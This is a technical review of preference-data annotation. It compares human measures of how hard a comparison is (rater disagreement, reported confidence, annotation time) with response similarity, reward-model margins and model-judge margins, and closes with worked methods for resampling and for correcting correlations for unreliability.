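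In one of their examples, all weights are 1 and the options score (10, 7, 9) and (3, 15, 5). The totals are 26 and 23, a gap of 3. The attributes differ by 7, 8 and 4, so R = 3/19 = 0.16. Replacing the first option with (3, 14, 9) keeps its total at 26, but the differences become 0, 1 and 4. R rises to 3/5 = 0.60, and the model predicts an easier choice.

Shubatt and Yang tested this with 662 choices between phone plans. Participants had to find the cheaper plan for a customer whose data use they knew, so each problem had a right answer. When a problem was repeated, participants switched plans about 5% of the time if one plan was better on nearly everything, and more than four times as often at the lowest ratios. At low ratios they also made more mistakes, felt less sure and took longer. These relationships held after the researchers controlled for the exact difference in cost.

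The same pattern appeared in choices between lotteries and between payments at different dates. For lotteries, Enke and Shubatt found that complexity explained more of the estimated errors than closeness in value did.

These findings come from options with a few numerical attributes. A language model's response has no agreed list of attributes or weights for them, and similar wording is weak evidence that the distance d between two responses is small. Changing one digit, for example, barely alters the text but can remove most of the response's value.

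The effect could still plausibly carry over. The false withdrawal age in the ninth paragraph of a pension answer would be much easier to spot if the other response were otherwise identical. A rater who didn't know the rule would at least see which number to look up.

### Which effect should be stronger

A simple calculation shows how the two arguments can both be reasonable and still conflict. Suppose two responses differ on some number of points, each worth one unit and equally likely to favour either response. Extra points of difference tend to increase the overall gap, but many of them cancel out:

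| Points of difference | Average gap | Average ratio (gap divided by points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 0.20 |

The most similar responses are the hardest to compare if difficulty depends only on the gap, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but the easiest if it depends on the ratio.

The balance changes when one response is better overall, perhaps because a stronger model wrote it. If three in four points favour the same response, the average ratio levels off near 0.5 as differences accumulate, so extra differences add much less difficulty. Similarity could therefore relate to difficulty differently in a dataset that compares two samples from one model than in one that compares strong models with weak ones.

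### Three invented pairs

Suppose one user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, another asks how to stop pasta sticking, and a third asks what to do after failing a driving test, where the rules require a wait of ten working days before a retake.

| Pair | Response A | Response B | Word overlap | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit | The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. | The Berlin Wall fell in November 1999. | 0.75 | 1 |
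| Paraphrase | Stir the pasta often while it cooks. | Keep giving it a stir as it boils. | 0.17 | 7 |
| Trade-off | You must wait ten working days before another test. | Sorry to hear that! Many people fail, and you can retry next week. | 0.05 | 13 |

More similar responses are not always harder to compare. The Berlin Wall answers are the most similar pair, but anyone who knows when the wall fell can spot the wrong digit and choose in seconds. The pasta answers are almost equally good, so a forced choice between them is close to random. The driving-test answers are the least similar pair, but raters have to weigh accuracy against kindness, and people will weigh them differently.

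Embedding similarity probably wouldn't fix the order. It would be high for the pasta answers, which are paraphrases, but also for the two dates, so the dates, an easy pair, would be ranked next to the pasta answers, a near-tie.

Shubatt and Yang's ratio, R, does better. If the wrong date lowers a response's score by 3 units and nothing else differs, R is 1. If response A in the driving-test pair gains 2 units for accuracy and loses 1.5 for tone, R is 0.5/3.5 = 0.14. For the pasta answers, any small differences cancel and R is 0. But these scores are invented, and anyone who had real ones would already know the quality gap.

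Real responses can cause the same problem. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model had to write a sentence using "kitchen", "sit" and "table". One response was "A man sits at a table in a kitchen" and the other was "The kitchen sits at the table". The two share half their distinct words, but the first is plainly better. In another example, two sentences about swimming pools have an overlap of only 0.31, but the comparison was a tie.

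### What preference data show

Boubdir and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They ranked prompts by how dissimilar two models' responses were and checked how often human judgments ended in a tie. For two sizes of Flan-T5, ties were 54.6% less common among the fifth of prompts with the most dissimilar responses than in a random selection. For two sizes of Dolly, they were 22.4% less common.

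For Flan-T5, ties were 48.7% less common than average in the more dissimilar half of the prompts, so they must have been nearly three times as common in the other half. The effect was weaker and less consistent across model families. Between Flan-T5 and Dolly, selecting the top fifth of prompts by the same measure increased ties by 1.4%, while selecting them by an alternative measure reduced ties by 9.9%. Between MPT-7B and Falcon-7B, the first measure did better than the alternative, and the reduction in ties was largest in the top fifth. The researchers attribute the smaller gains mainly to ties already being rarer between families.

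But their dissimilarity scores don't compare the words. Each model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and the main score, KL divergence, compares the two lists of probabilities position by position. Two different sentences would count as identical if the models were equally confident at each position. A high score could therefore mean that one model was much less sure than the other on that prompt and may have written a worse answer.

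Their tie rate also combines two kinds of difficulty. Up to ten people judged the responses, and a comparison counted as a tie if they either split almost evenly or saw no difference. The models date from 2023 or earlier and have at most 12 billion parameters, so their mistakes were probably more obvious than those of current models.

Ties in public chatbot comparisons are harder to interpret. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three datasets in which 30–40% of votes were ties. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. They suggest that both models often succeed on very easy prompts and give matching answers to objective ones. If so, similar responses would produce ties that people find easy to judge, but the study didn't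 measure similarity.

Tang and colleagues also found that ties were hardly more common between models with similar overall ratings. But *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports that ties were more common between well-matched models. The two studies may count ties differently, since ties were much rarer in the second. Until someone explains the disagreement, tie rates are weak evidence that similar models produce hard comparisons.

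For PreferRead, the mouse-tracking dataset, de Langis and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of the two responses using Sentence-BERT, an embedding model. They found no correlation between similarity and how often raters re-read a response, though they don't give a coefficient.

This says little about difficulty because re-reading is only an indirect measure of it. Re-reading went with more agreement and looping with less, so it's unclear whether re-reading should become more or less common if similar pairs are harder. Raters also differed widely in how often they went back, and they may have less need to re-read a second response that says nearly the same thing as the first. Comparing similarity with agreement would be more informative, and PreferRead already has three judgments on each pair.

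None of these studies reports a correlation between text similarity and agreement, reported preference strength or annotation time across preference pairs. The evidence doesn't establish even whether more similar pairs are harder or easier, so a high similarity score alone is not a good reason to label a pair hard.

Similarity may still be useful for deciding which responses to show raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that responses sampled from a model in the usual way are so alike that training methods struggle to learn common human preferences from them. If every response is formal, for example, raters can't show that they would prefer a casual one. The study's Community Alignment dataset uses a sampling method that makes the responses differ more. It also has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, which would give a much more precise measure of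 agreement than the three or four votes in most datasets.

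## Comparing human signals with difficulty estimated by models

If a reward model scores two responses almost equally, or a model judge picks a different winner when asked again, the pair is probably hard for that model, but people may not find it hard.

### How the estimates work

The simplest estimate is the reward-model margin, |r_A − r_B|, where the r's are the scores of the two responses.

A model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade responses or choose between them. If it grades them, its margin is the difference between the two grades. If it only picks winners, researchers can have it compare each response with many others, fit the Bradley–Terry model to the results, and use the gap between the two fitted scores as the margin.

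| Estimate | Sign of a hard pair | Link to human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model margin | The two scores are close | Trained on human votes |
| Judge margin | The two grades are close | Seldom trained on the votes under study |
| Repeated judgments | The winner or margin changes between runs | As for the judge |
| Several models | The models choose different responses | Depends on the models |
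| Loss or confidence during training | The loss stays high, or the model learns the pair late | Human votes supply both the training data and the "correct" answer |

A reward model's margin is not independent of agreement between raters, because the model was trained on their votes. Testing it on new pairs rules out memorisation, but its scores still reflect those raters' preferences. General-purpose judges are more independent, although many were also trained partly on human preferences.

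Training loss and margin can rank the same pairs differently. Suppose the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one in the first pair, the same in the second, and 2 points lower in the third. The losses are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13. The second pair is the hardest by margin, but the third is the hardest by loss, even though the model is confident about it. A high loss means that the recorded vote contradicts the model's prediction, and the cause could be divided opinion, a hidden gap or a careless click.

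A small margin can predict human disagreement even when most of the pairs that raters disagree on have larger margins. Suppose raters disagree on 300 of 1,000 pairs. A model gives 100 pairs a small margin, and raters disagree on 60 of those. A small margin is then a useful warning, because raters disagree on 60% of these pairs and only 30% overall. But the other 240 pairs they disagree on have larger margins, so a search for small margins would miss four in five.

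### Judge margins and people's choices

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReFigBench*, found that a model judge's choices match people's much more often when the gap between its scores for the two options is large. Coding agents rebuilt 1,000 scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, and GPT-5.4 graded each slide out of 100 for text, structure, layout, editability and visual detail. People saw the original figure with two of the slides, and chose the better slide or declared a tie.

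They named a winner in 2,990 of 4,270 judgments. GPT-5.4 had given the winner the higher grade in 72.4% of these (95% interval 70.7 to 74.1).

| Judge's margin (points) | Judgments, one run | Judge matched the person | Judgments, average of three runs | Judge matched the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 306 | 46.7% | 395 | 53.2% |
| 2 to under 5 | 610 | 58.2% | 624 | 60.7% |
| 5 to under 10 | 816 | 70.2% | 842 | 75.7% |
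| 10 or more | 1,258 | 87.0% | 1,090 | 90.9% |

Averaging grades over three runs raised the overall match to 75.1%, excluding 39 judgments where the average grades were equal. Averaging helps because a single grade is noisy. The same slide's grade had a standard deviation of 3.0 to 3.8 points between runs. The difference between two grades would therefore have a standard deviation of about 4 to 5 points, so margins under two points are mostly noise.

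The table shows only how often the judge matches people, but a high match rate implies that people also agree with each other. If a share p of people prefer the judge's choice on a pair, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The average of this probability over many pairs is at least its value at the average p. An 87.0% match therefore means that people who name a winner agree with each other at least 77% of the time.

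The same reasoning doesn't work for small margins. If the judge matches people about half the time, people might be split on every pair, or they might all agree and the judge might be wrong on half the pairs. So the table shows that large margins predict agreement among people, but not that small margins predict disagreement.

A small judge margin only weakly predicts a human tie. Fan and colleagues also treated the judge's result as a tie whenever its margin was at or below a threshold, and measured how often it matched the human answer, with ties included. They matched 51.2% of the time with a threshold of zero, 52.6% with two points and 50.9% with five. By a rough calculation from these figures, people declared ties in about 40% of comparisons with a margin of up to two points, compared with 30% overall, and fewer than a third of all human ties fell in that range.

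Fan and colleagues also report that people agreed with each other on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person judged. They conclude that the judge matches a person more often than two people match each other. The comparison looks uneven because the 59.1% corresponds to 91 of all 154 pairs, so it probably counts a tie as an answer, while the judge's 72.4% leaves ties out. With ties included, the judge's best figure is 52.6%. The human figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 67%.

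Some mismatches between the judge and the raters are unrelated to difficulty. A quarter of the judge's points were for editability, and slides made with a specialised workflow tended to look better but be harder to edit. For two of the coding agents, people ranked the specialised slides higher while the judge ranked them lower, even though people had been told to consider editability too. A large margin in the judge's scores can therefore come from a quality that raters give less weight.

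### A direct test with many votes per pair

*STATe-of-Thoughts* has enough votes per pair to check whether people disagree more when a model judge's margin is small. GPT-5-mini made 50,000 comparisons among 5,000 arguments for banning single-use plastics, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry score to each argument. They picked 50 pairs with small, medium and large score gaps. Each of 288 people judged ten pairs, giving about 58 votes per pair.

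| Gap in the judge's scores | Pairs | Two people agreed | Average size of the majority | Judge matched the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 1) | 17 | 58.4% | 67.2% | 12 of 17 |
| Medium (1 to 2) | 17 | 51.5% | 59.3% | 12 of 17 |
| Large (2 or more) | 16 | 58.3% | 69.3% | 12 of 16 |

People agreed just as often on pairs with a small gap as on pairs with a large one, but each group had so few pairs that the study could easily have missed a modest link between gap size and agreement.

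The judge's choices had a correlation of 0.493 with the share of people who preferred each argument, and 0.657 on the large-gap pairs. The higher figure comes from only 16 pairs and has a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.87, so the correlation may not be stronger there. Both figures measure whether the judge and people favour the same argument, not whether they find the same pairs hard.

The study also checked whether human disagreement predicts the judge's mistakes. The judge matched the majority somewhat more often when the majority was larger (a correlation of 0.300), mainly because of the large-gap pairs, where the correlation was 0.609. This result concerns the judge's accuracy rather than its margin, which can be large even when the judge is wrong.

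*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI caregiving agents, reports a similar correlation. Across 400 comparisons, the difference between a judge's scores for the two responses had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the direction of the human vote. The study takes this to suggest that the judge captures how strongly people prefer one response as well as which one they prefer.

But most of that correlation could come just from the judge and people picking the same side, which they did 81.3% of the time. Even if the sizes of the judge's margins were random, the correlation would be about 0.54, assuming people preferred each side equally often and there were no ties. A better test would ignore which side was picked and correlate the size of the judge's margin with the size of the human majority.

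### When margins reflect the judge

A margin of zero sometimes says more about a judge's grading habits than about the pair. Chang and colleagues had 25 models grade customer-service transcripts one at a time on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a model as right on a pair if it gave a higher grade to the transcript in which the agent had instructions to perform better, and as wrong if the grades were equal. The last column of the table removes the ties:

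| Judge | Distinct grades used | Pairs with equal grades | Right on all pairs | Right on pairs with unequal grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69 | 4.1% | 85.1% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 | 4.9% | 78.7% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34 | 23.4% | 69.5% | 91% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 | 27.4% | 68.1% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 17 | 56.9% | 36.8% | 85% |

Qwen3 4B gave equal grades to over half the pairs, while Claude Opus 5 did so for about one in 25, so most of the pairs Qwen3 4B tied can't be near-ties in general. A judge that uses few distinct grades will make many pairs look hard, so its margins aren't comparable with those of a judge that uses many. The last column suggests that coarse grading explains much of the difference in accuracy, though it favors judges with many ties because it leaves out the pairs they couldn't separate.

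Repeating a model's judgment has a similar limitation. Across three runs, the average standard deviation of Claude Haiku 4.5's grades rounded to 0.000 because the researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Its near-perfect consistency therefore doesn't indicate which pairs are hard. Even with some randomness, repeated runs only measure how stable one model's judgments are. For example, a model that always prefers longer responses will make the same choice every time, even on a pair where people disagree about whether the longer response is better.

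Using several models avoids relying on one judge, but models can share preferences. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 19 model judges and found that any two of them agreed on the better response 76.7% of the time on average when each judged a pair of responses once. The models therefore disagree often enough to calculate a vote share across them, as with human raters.

It is less clear whether that vote share reflects human opinion. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight models judge pairs of responses containing advertising. Their majority vote matched the human answer (first response, second response or tie) only about half the time. One eight-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences did slightly better than all eight judges combined. Adding judges reduces random error but can't remove a bias they share.

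### Reward-model margins on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give smaller margins to contested pairs, where raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was clear. They trained models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They also tested two larger public reward models, Nemotron and Skywork, but only on MultiPref because both had been trained on HelpSteer2.

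The Bradley–Terry models learned from preferences, while the regression models learned to predict each response's helpfulness score. The researchers trained each type once on labels that combined the raters' votes and once on the raters' individual labels.

The table compares pairs on which nobody opposed the majority's choice with pairs that most raters called ties. Margins for Skywork and the Bradley–Terry models are the probability that the higher-scoring response wins, so 0.5 means no preference. The other margins are differences in score.

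| Reward model | Data | Margin, agreed preference | Margin, agreed tie | Detection of strongly contested pairs (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | MultiPref | 7.33 | 3.48 | 0.400 |
| Skywork | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.494 |
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.458 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.438 |
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.482 |
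| Bradley–Terry, every label | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined labels | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 0.488 |
| Regression, every label | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.481 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen strongly contested pair (one with clear preferences on both sides) has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair that isn't strongly contested. A value of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than chance. All eight models scored below 0.5, so small margins don't identify strongly contested pairs.

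Every model gave smaller margins to pairs that annotators agreed were ties than to pairs where they agreed on a preference. This fits the idea that margins can be used to detect near-ties but not divided opinion.

For the regression model trained on combined labels, the average margin was 0.86 on agreed ties, 1.22 on contested pairs, 1.34 on strongly contested pairs and 1.57 on agreed preferences. The contested pairs are therefore about halfway between agreed ties and agreed preferences, and the strongly contested pairs are about two-thirds of the way. Zhang and colleagues describe reward models as treating contested pairs much like agreed preferences, which slightly overstates the result for this model. But margins rose when opposition was stronger, and they should have fallen if they measured human disagreement.

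### Why training hides disagreement

Combining the votes into a majority label before training removes the disagreement. If four raters split three to one, the label is the same as for a unanimous vote. The Bradley–Terry loss then keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, so that pair's label doesn't limit the gap. If the model trained on all four votes, the loss for that pair would be lowest at a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance that the majority's choice is preferred.

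Datasets with one vote per pair have the same problem. The model can only learn about disagreement from similar pairs with different outcomes.

Training on every vote didn't help much here, though it should in theory. On MultiPref, it reduced the Bradley–Terry model's margin from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed preferences and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties. The model became less confident overall, and its AUROC fell slightly.

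A likely reason is that these models give each response a single score. If 65% of raters like detailed answers and 35% like short ones, the model learns to score detailed answers higher, but the scores can't represent the minority's preference. The model may then produce the same gap for a pair that divides people by length as for a pair where everyone thinks one response is slightly better. Contested responses also often differ in obvious ways, such as length or format, which give the model many differences on which to base different scores.

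Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a range of opinions. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and ranks pairs by

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

where λ is a weight tuned on separate data. A low value means that the expected gap is small compared with the expected spread of opinion. This raised AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with about the same accuracy at predicting preferences as the standard models.

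Another version predicts how likely raters are to give a response each score from 1 to 5, and treats the response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. It reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These are improvements, but even the best model ranks a strongly contested pair as more divisive than another pair only about 65% of the time. It also learned from individual votes, so it isn't independent evidence of difficulty.

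Model judges had the same trouble with contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues allowed a judge to declare ties and recorded how often it picked a winner:

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| All contested pairs | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly contested pairs | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On both datasets, the judge was at least as decisive on pairs that people strongly disagreed about as on pairs where they agreed. It behaved like a single rater with strong preferences. For example, when people disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A judge's margin is therefore closer to the strength of preference one person reports than to disagreement between people.

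### Pairs that a model judge rejected

Chang and colleagues used model judges to filter their transcript pairs, so the judges' choices can be compared with human confidence. Each judge read both transcripts and chose the better one, and the researchers dropped the pair if that choice differed from the intended one. A small Nemotron model judged the pairs first, and gpt-oss-120b then judged those that remained. The table covers the 150 pairs that have human confidence ratings, from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain).

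| Judge | Pairs kept | Mean human confidence | Pairs rejected | Mean human confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 114 | 1.49 | 36 | 1.49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 104 | 1.51 | 10 | 1.30 |

People were equally confident about the pairs that Nemotron kept and the pairs it rejected. For gpt-oss-120b, confidence differed by 0.21, but with a p-value of 0.172 this could easily be chance. Chang and colleagues estimate that the smallest difference they could have detected was about 0.20, which is roughly right for Nemotron. For gpt-oss-120b, which rejected only ten pairs, the standard formula with 80% power gives about 0.4, so the study could have missed a substantial difference.

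Agreement between people barely changed either. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.350 on all 150 pairs and 0.369 on the 114 that Nemotron kept.

A judge can reject a pair by a wide margin, so these results don't show that a judge's margin is unrelated to human confidence. On the 36 pairs that Nemotron rejected, the human majority agreed with Nemotron on 22 and with the intended answer on 14. In most of these cases, the agent that was supposed to do worse had apparently done better. Such a pair could be easy for everyone to judge, so there is little reason to expect people to be less confident about it.

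### Difficulty measures in classification

*Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) provides evidence on confidence during training from three datasets, all for classification rather than preference comparison. In SNLI and MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In DynaSent, it is to decide whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

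They used 29 models: 24 small versions of BERT, an older type of language model, and five models with about a billion parameters each. They compared human disagreement with 11 model-based indicators, counting three settings of one method separately. Six of the indicators don't use the human label. These include disagreement between models, the average entropy of each model's predictions, and the number of labels a model needs to list to be fairly sure of including the right one. The other five check the models against the majority human label, for example by measuring how early in training a model learns it or how much probability the model gives it on average.

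The table shows the range of rank correlations between these indicators and the entropy of the human votes.

| Data | Models | Indicators that ignore the human label | Indicators that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Small | 0.24 to 0.39 | 0.37 to 0.44 |
| SNLI | About a billion parameters | 0.19 to 0.28 | 0.35 to 0.37 |
| MNLI | Small | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| MNLI | About a billion parameters | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.17 to 0.20 |
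| DynaSent | Small | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.11 to 0.14 |
| DynaSent | About a billion parameters | −0.13 to 0.15 | 0.18 to 0.19 |

The correlations are mostly positive but low. By contrast, any two of the indicators that use the human label correlated at about 0.9 or more on SNLI and MNLI. The model-based measures can therefore agree closely with each other but predict human disagreement poorly.

The higher figures in the last column partly result from counting model errors against the majority label. When people are almost evenly split, a few votes decide that label, and no model can predict it reliably. Human disagreement then causes apparent model errors, even if it is unrelated to the model's own confidence.

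Mickus and colleagues also found that indicators based only on confidence can't distinguish a model that is certain and right from one that is certain and wrong. Models made more errors on items where people disagreed. About 67% to 72% of the time, an SNLI item that most models got wrong had more human disagreement than one that most got right. On MNLI, this figure was 58% to 61%.

As with the reward models, Mickus and colleagues tried to preserve disagreement by training classifiers on the full spread of votes for each DynaSent item instead of the majority label. For the billion-parameter models, this raised the correlation between average prediction entropy and human disagreement from 0.12 to 0.20. The best indicator, which also used the majority label, reached 0.23. DynaSent has only five votes per item, so noise in the human measure probably lowers these correlations. They also expect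 more accurate models to match human disagreement better, and all of their models were far smaller than those people now use as judges.

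## Calculating how well the signals agree in one dataset

MultiPref records votes, reported strength and annotation time for the same preference pairs, so anyone can calculate how closely those three signals agree. The same procedure works for any dataset that keeps every vote and gives each rater an identifier:

1. Make a table with one row per preference pair and one column per signal. With one row per vote, a pair with five raters would count for more than a pair with three.
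2. Code every signal so that a higher number means a harder pair. For disagreement, use the share of two-rater combinations that prefer different responses. Reverse reported strength, reported confidence and the model margin, and leave cleaned annotation time as it is. Counting similar responses as harder is only a guess, and a negative correlation would count against it.
3. Take disagreement from different raters than strength, confidence and time, for the same reason that Khorasani and colleagues held out one rater in their audit. With four raters per pair, two supply the votes and the other two supply everything else. There are six ways to assign these roles, so average the results over all six.
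4. Rank the pairs on each signal and correlate the ranks. This is Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 whenever two signals put the pairs in the same order, even if the relation between them is curved.
5. Resample both prompts and raters to get a 95% interval.
6. Adjust for length, topic and rater, then report the correlations both before and after.

Resampling prompts means drawing them at random from the dataset, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some will appear more than once and others not at all. The whole calculation is repeated on a few thousand such samples, and the middle 95% of the results is kept. Khorasani and colleagues drew whole prompts rather than single pairs, because two pairs that share a prompt may be hard for the same reason.

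Raters need the same treatment, since one unusual person can affect dozens of pairs. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using ratings of single texts rather than preference comparisons. In one simulation, they compared two models using 5,000 safety ratings. The p-value was 0.045 when each resample kept the same raters across all conversations, but 0.019 when it drew raters afresh for every conversation. Drawing raters afresh ignores that each person rates many items, so it made the evidence look stronger than it was.

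Their first method needs every rater to have judged every item, which almost never happens with preference pairs. A workable substitute is to draw prompts and raters separately, with replacement, and weight each vote by the number of times its prompt was drawn multiplied by the number of times its rater was drawn. Two copies of the same rater must not count as agreement between two people. In each resample, about 31% of pairs with three votes will keep fewer than two different raters and drop out, so the intervals will probably be a little too wide.

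### Why a real link can look weak

Suppose opinion is split 60/40 on half the pairs in a dataset and 90/10 on the other half, and an indicator always identifies the harder half. To check the indicator, someone collects three votes per pair and records whether the raters were unanimous.

By the earlier formula, raters are unanimous on 28% of the harder pairs and 73% of the easier ones. Out of 1,000 pairs, that gives:

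| | Unanimous | Split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Harder half (60/40) | 140 | 360 |
| Easier half (90/10) | 365 | 135 |

The correlation between the indicator and unanimity is the difference between the two rates, multiplied by the indicator's standard deviation and divided by that of unanimity. Both standard deviations are about 0.5, so the correlation is −0.45. It can't be stronger, because the indicator is perfect and all the noise comes from having only three votes.

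More votes help, but only with a measure that uses them well:

| Votes per pair | Correlation with unanimity | Correlation with the share of two-rater combinations that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −0.60 |
| 10 | −0.45 | −0.76 |
| 20 | −0.25 | −0.87 |

Unanimity gets worse after a while because, with 20 raters, somebody dissents on most of the easy pairs too.

Real indicators are also noisy. If only half of an indicator's variance is repeatable, the ceiling on the correlation with three votes falls from 0.45 to 0.32. An observed correlation of 0.25 could then reflect a strong link.

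Noise can also make two groups of raters seem to have different tastes. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, had people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur judge facial expressions in the same videos. They show that chance-corrected agreement (kappa) between two groups is roughly the agreement within each group multiplied by the correlation between the groups' true average judgments. If kappa is 0.3 within each group, it will be about 0.3 between them even if their true average judgments are identical. A low kappa between experts and crowdworkers therefore means little until you compare it with the kappa within each group.

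But noise doesn't explain every weak correlation. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), which studies benchmark questions rather than preference pairs, estimates each question's difficulty from which models answer it correctly. On most datasets, it finds little or no positive correlation between these estimates and human-based measures of difficulty. The strongest correlations were 0.56 with answer length and 0.49 with the number of reasoning steps, each on a single mathematics dataset. Recounting the words in an answer gives the same number, so noise in a count like this can't explain a weak correlation.

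### Correcting for unreliability

The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that would reappear if you repeated it. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula that uses reliability to estimate how strongly two signals would correlate without noise:

r_true = r_observed / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If two signals correlate at 0.30 and have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the estimate is 0.30/√(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67. In the case above, unanimity among three raters has a reliability of about 0.20 and the perfect indicator has a reliability of 1, so the correction changes −0.45 to the correct value of −1.

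The formula can also show that a link is weak even after correction. In PreferRead, the correlation between reading time and disagreement was about 0.05, with disagreement measured by whether two raters agreed. That measure has a reliability of 0.10 in the 60/40 and 90/10 case. If its reliability were the same in PreferRead, and reading time had a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation would be only 0.22.

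You can estimate a signal's reliability by randomly dividing the raters on each pair into two halves, calculating the signal from each half, and correlating the two sets of values across pairs. A single split may give a misleading correlation by chance, so it's better to average over many. *Ruddit* (2021), which collected comparative judgments of how offensive Reddit comments are, averaged over 100 splits.

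The result is the reliability of half the raters. For signals that are averages, such as mean confidence, the Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability of all of them:

reliability of K ratings = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rating. In the step from half the raters to all of them, r is instead the correlation between the halves, and K is 2. A correlation of 0.33 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.66/1.33, or about 0.50, for the full set of raters.

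In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) checked the formula on judgments of how similar two words are. They collected two rounds of ratings for 353 word pairs, with 13 ratings per pair in each round. Predictions based on only two ratings per pair closely matched the actual agreement between the two rounds' averages. In the original version of that dataset, reliability was 0.59 for a single rating and 0.95 for the average of 13, so averaging can produce a very reliable measure from mediocre ratings.

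Reliability has to be estimated differently for signals that don't come from raters. For a reward model's margin, you can train the model again from another random starting point and correlate the two sets of margins. Text similarity computed by software is the same every time, so its reliability is 1, though this doesn't make it a good measure of difficulty.

If most pairs have only one rater, as in the Reddit summary data, you can't split the raters to estimate reliability. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) recommends trying a range of assumed reliabilities instead. If the observed correlation is 0.30 and one signal's reliability is 0.4, the corrected correlation is 0.53 when the other signal's reliability is assumed to be 0.8, and 0.87 when it is assumed to be 0.3. A conclusion that holds at only one end of that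 range depends on a guess about the reliability.

### When the correction misleads

The Spearman–Brown formula is for averages, and agreement isn't an average of separate ratings. Wong and Paritosh say they know of no equivalent formula for majority votes on yes-or-no questions.

This can cause a large error. In the 60/40 and 90/10 case with four votes per pair, the share of two-rater combinations that agree has a true reliability of 0.29. If you split the four raters into two halves of two, the agreement within one half correlates with the agreement within the other at 0.10, and Spearman–Brown raises this to only 0.18. The formula gives too low a value because the two halves contain only two combinations of raters, while the full set of four contains six. Correcting for unreliability with this underestimate turns the perfect indicator's correlation of −0.54 into −1.25, which is impossible,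 and a larger dataset would not fix the error.

A simple fix is to use the agreement within one half to compute the observed correlation too, and not to apply Spearman–Brown to the reliability of that agreement. The observed correlation is then −0.32, and dividing it by √0.10 gives −1.

In general, a reliability has to be for the same number of ratings as the measurement it corrects. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compares corrections with and without the Spearman–Brown step. Without it, the corrected correlation for peer-review data was above 1 in 42% of resamples. According to the study, this instability comes from the low reliability of one of its measures.

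Spearman's formula divides by reliability, so low reliability can make the corrected correlation far too large. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, used two training runs to correlate two scores of how difficult images are for a neural network to learn, separately for 100 classes of about 500 images. The formula gave correlations above 1 in absolute value in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Using separate runs to estimate the reliabilities wouldn't solve the problem, since an estimate can still fall just above zero.

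Capping impossible values at 1 isn't a good remedy either. In simulations with 50 items, three measurements of each and reliabilities of 0.2, the mean squared error was 0.52 with capping and 0.12 with no correction.

Li and Ni instead correct only if a statistical test shows that both reliabilities are above zero. They then divide by the upper end of each reliability's plausible range, so that the correction tends to be too small rather than too large. In the same simulations, this method made no correction 87% of the time. With 500 items, that fell to 12%, and the method reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. Preference datasets usually have thousands of pairs, which makes the correction more practical, but splitting a dataset into small topics could easily leave too few pairs in each.

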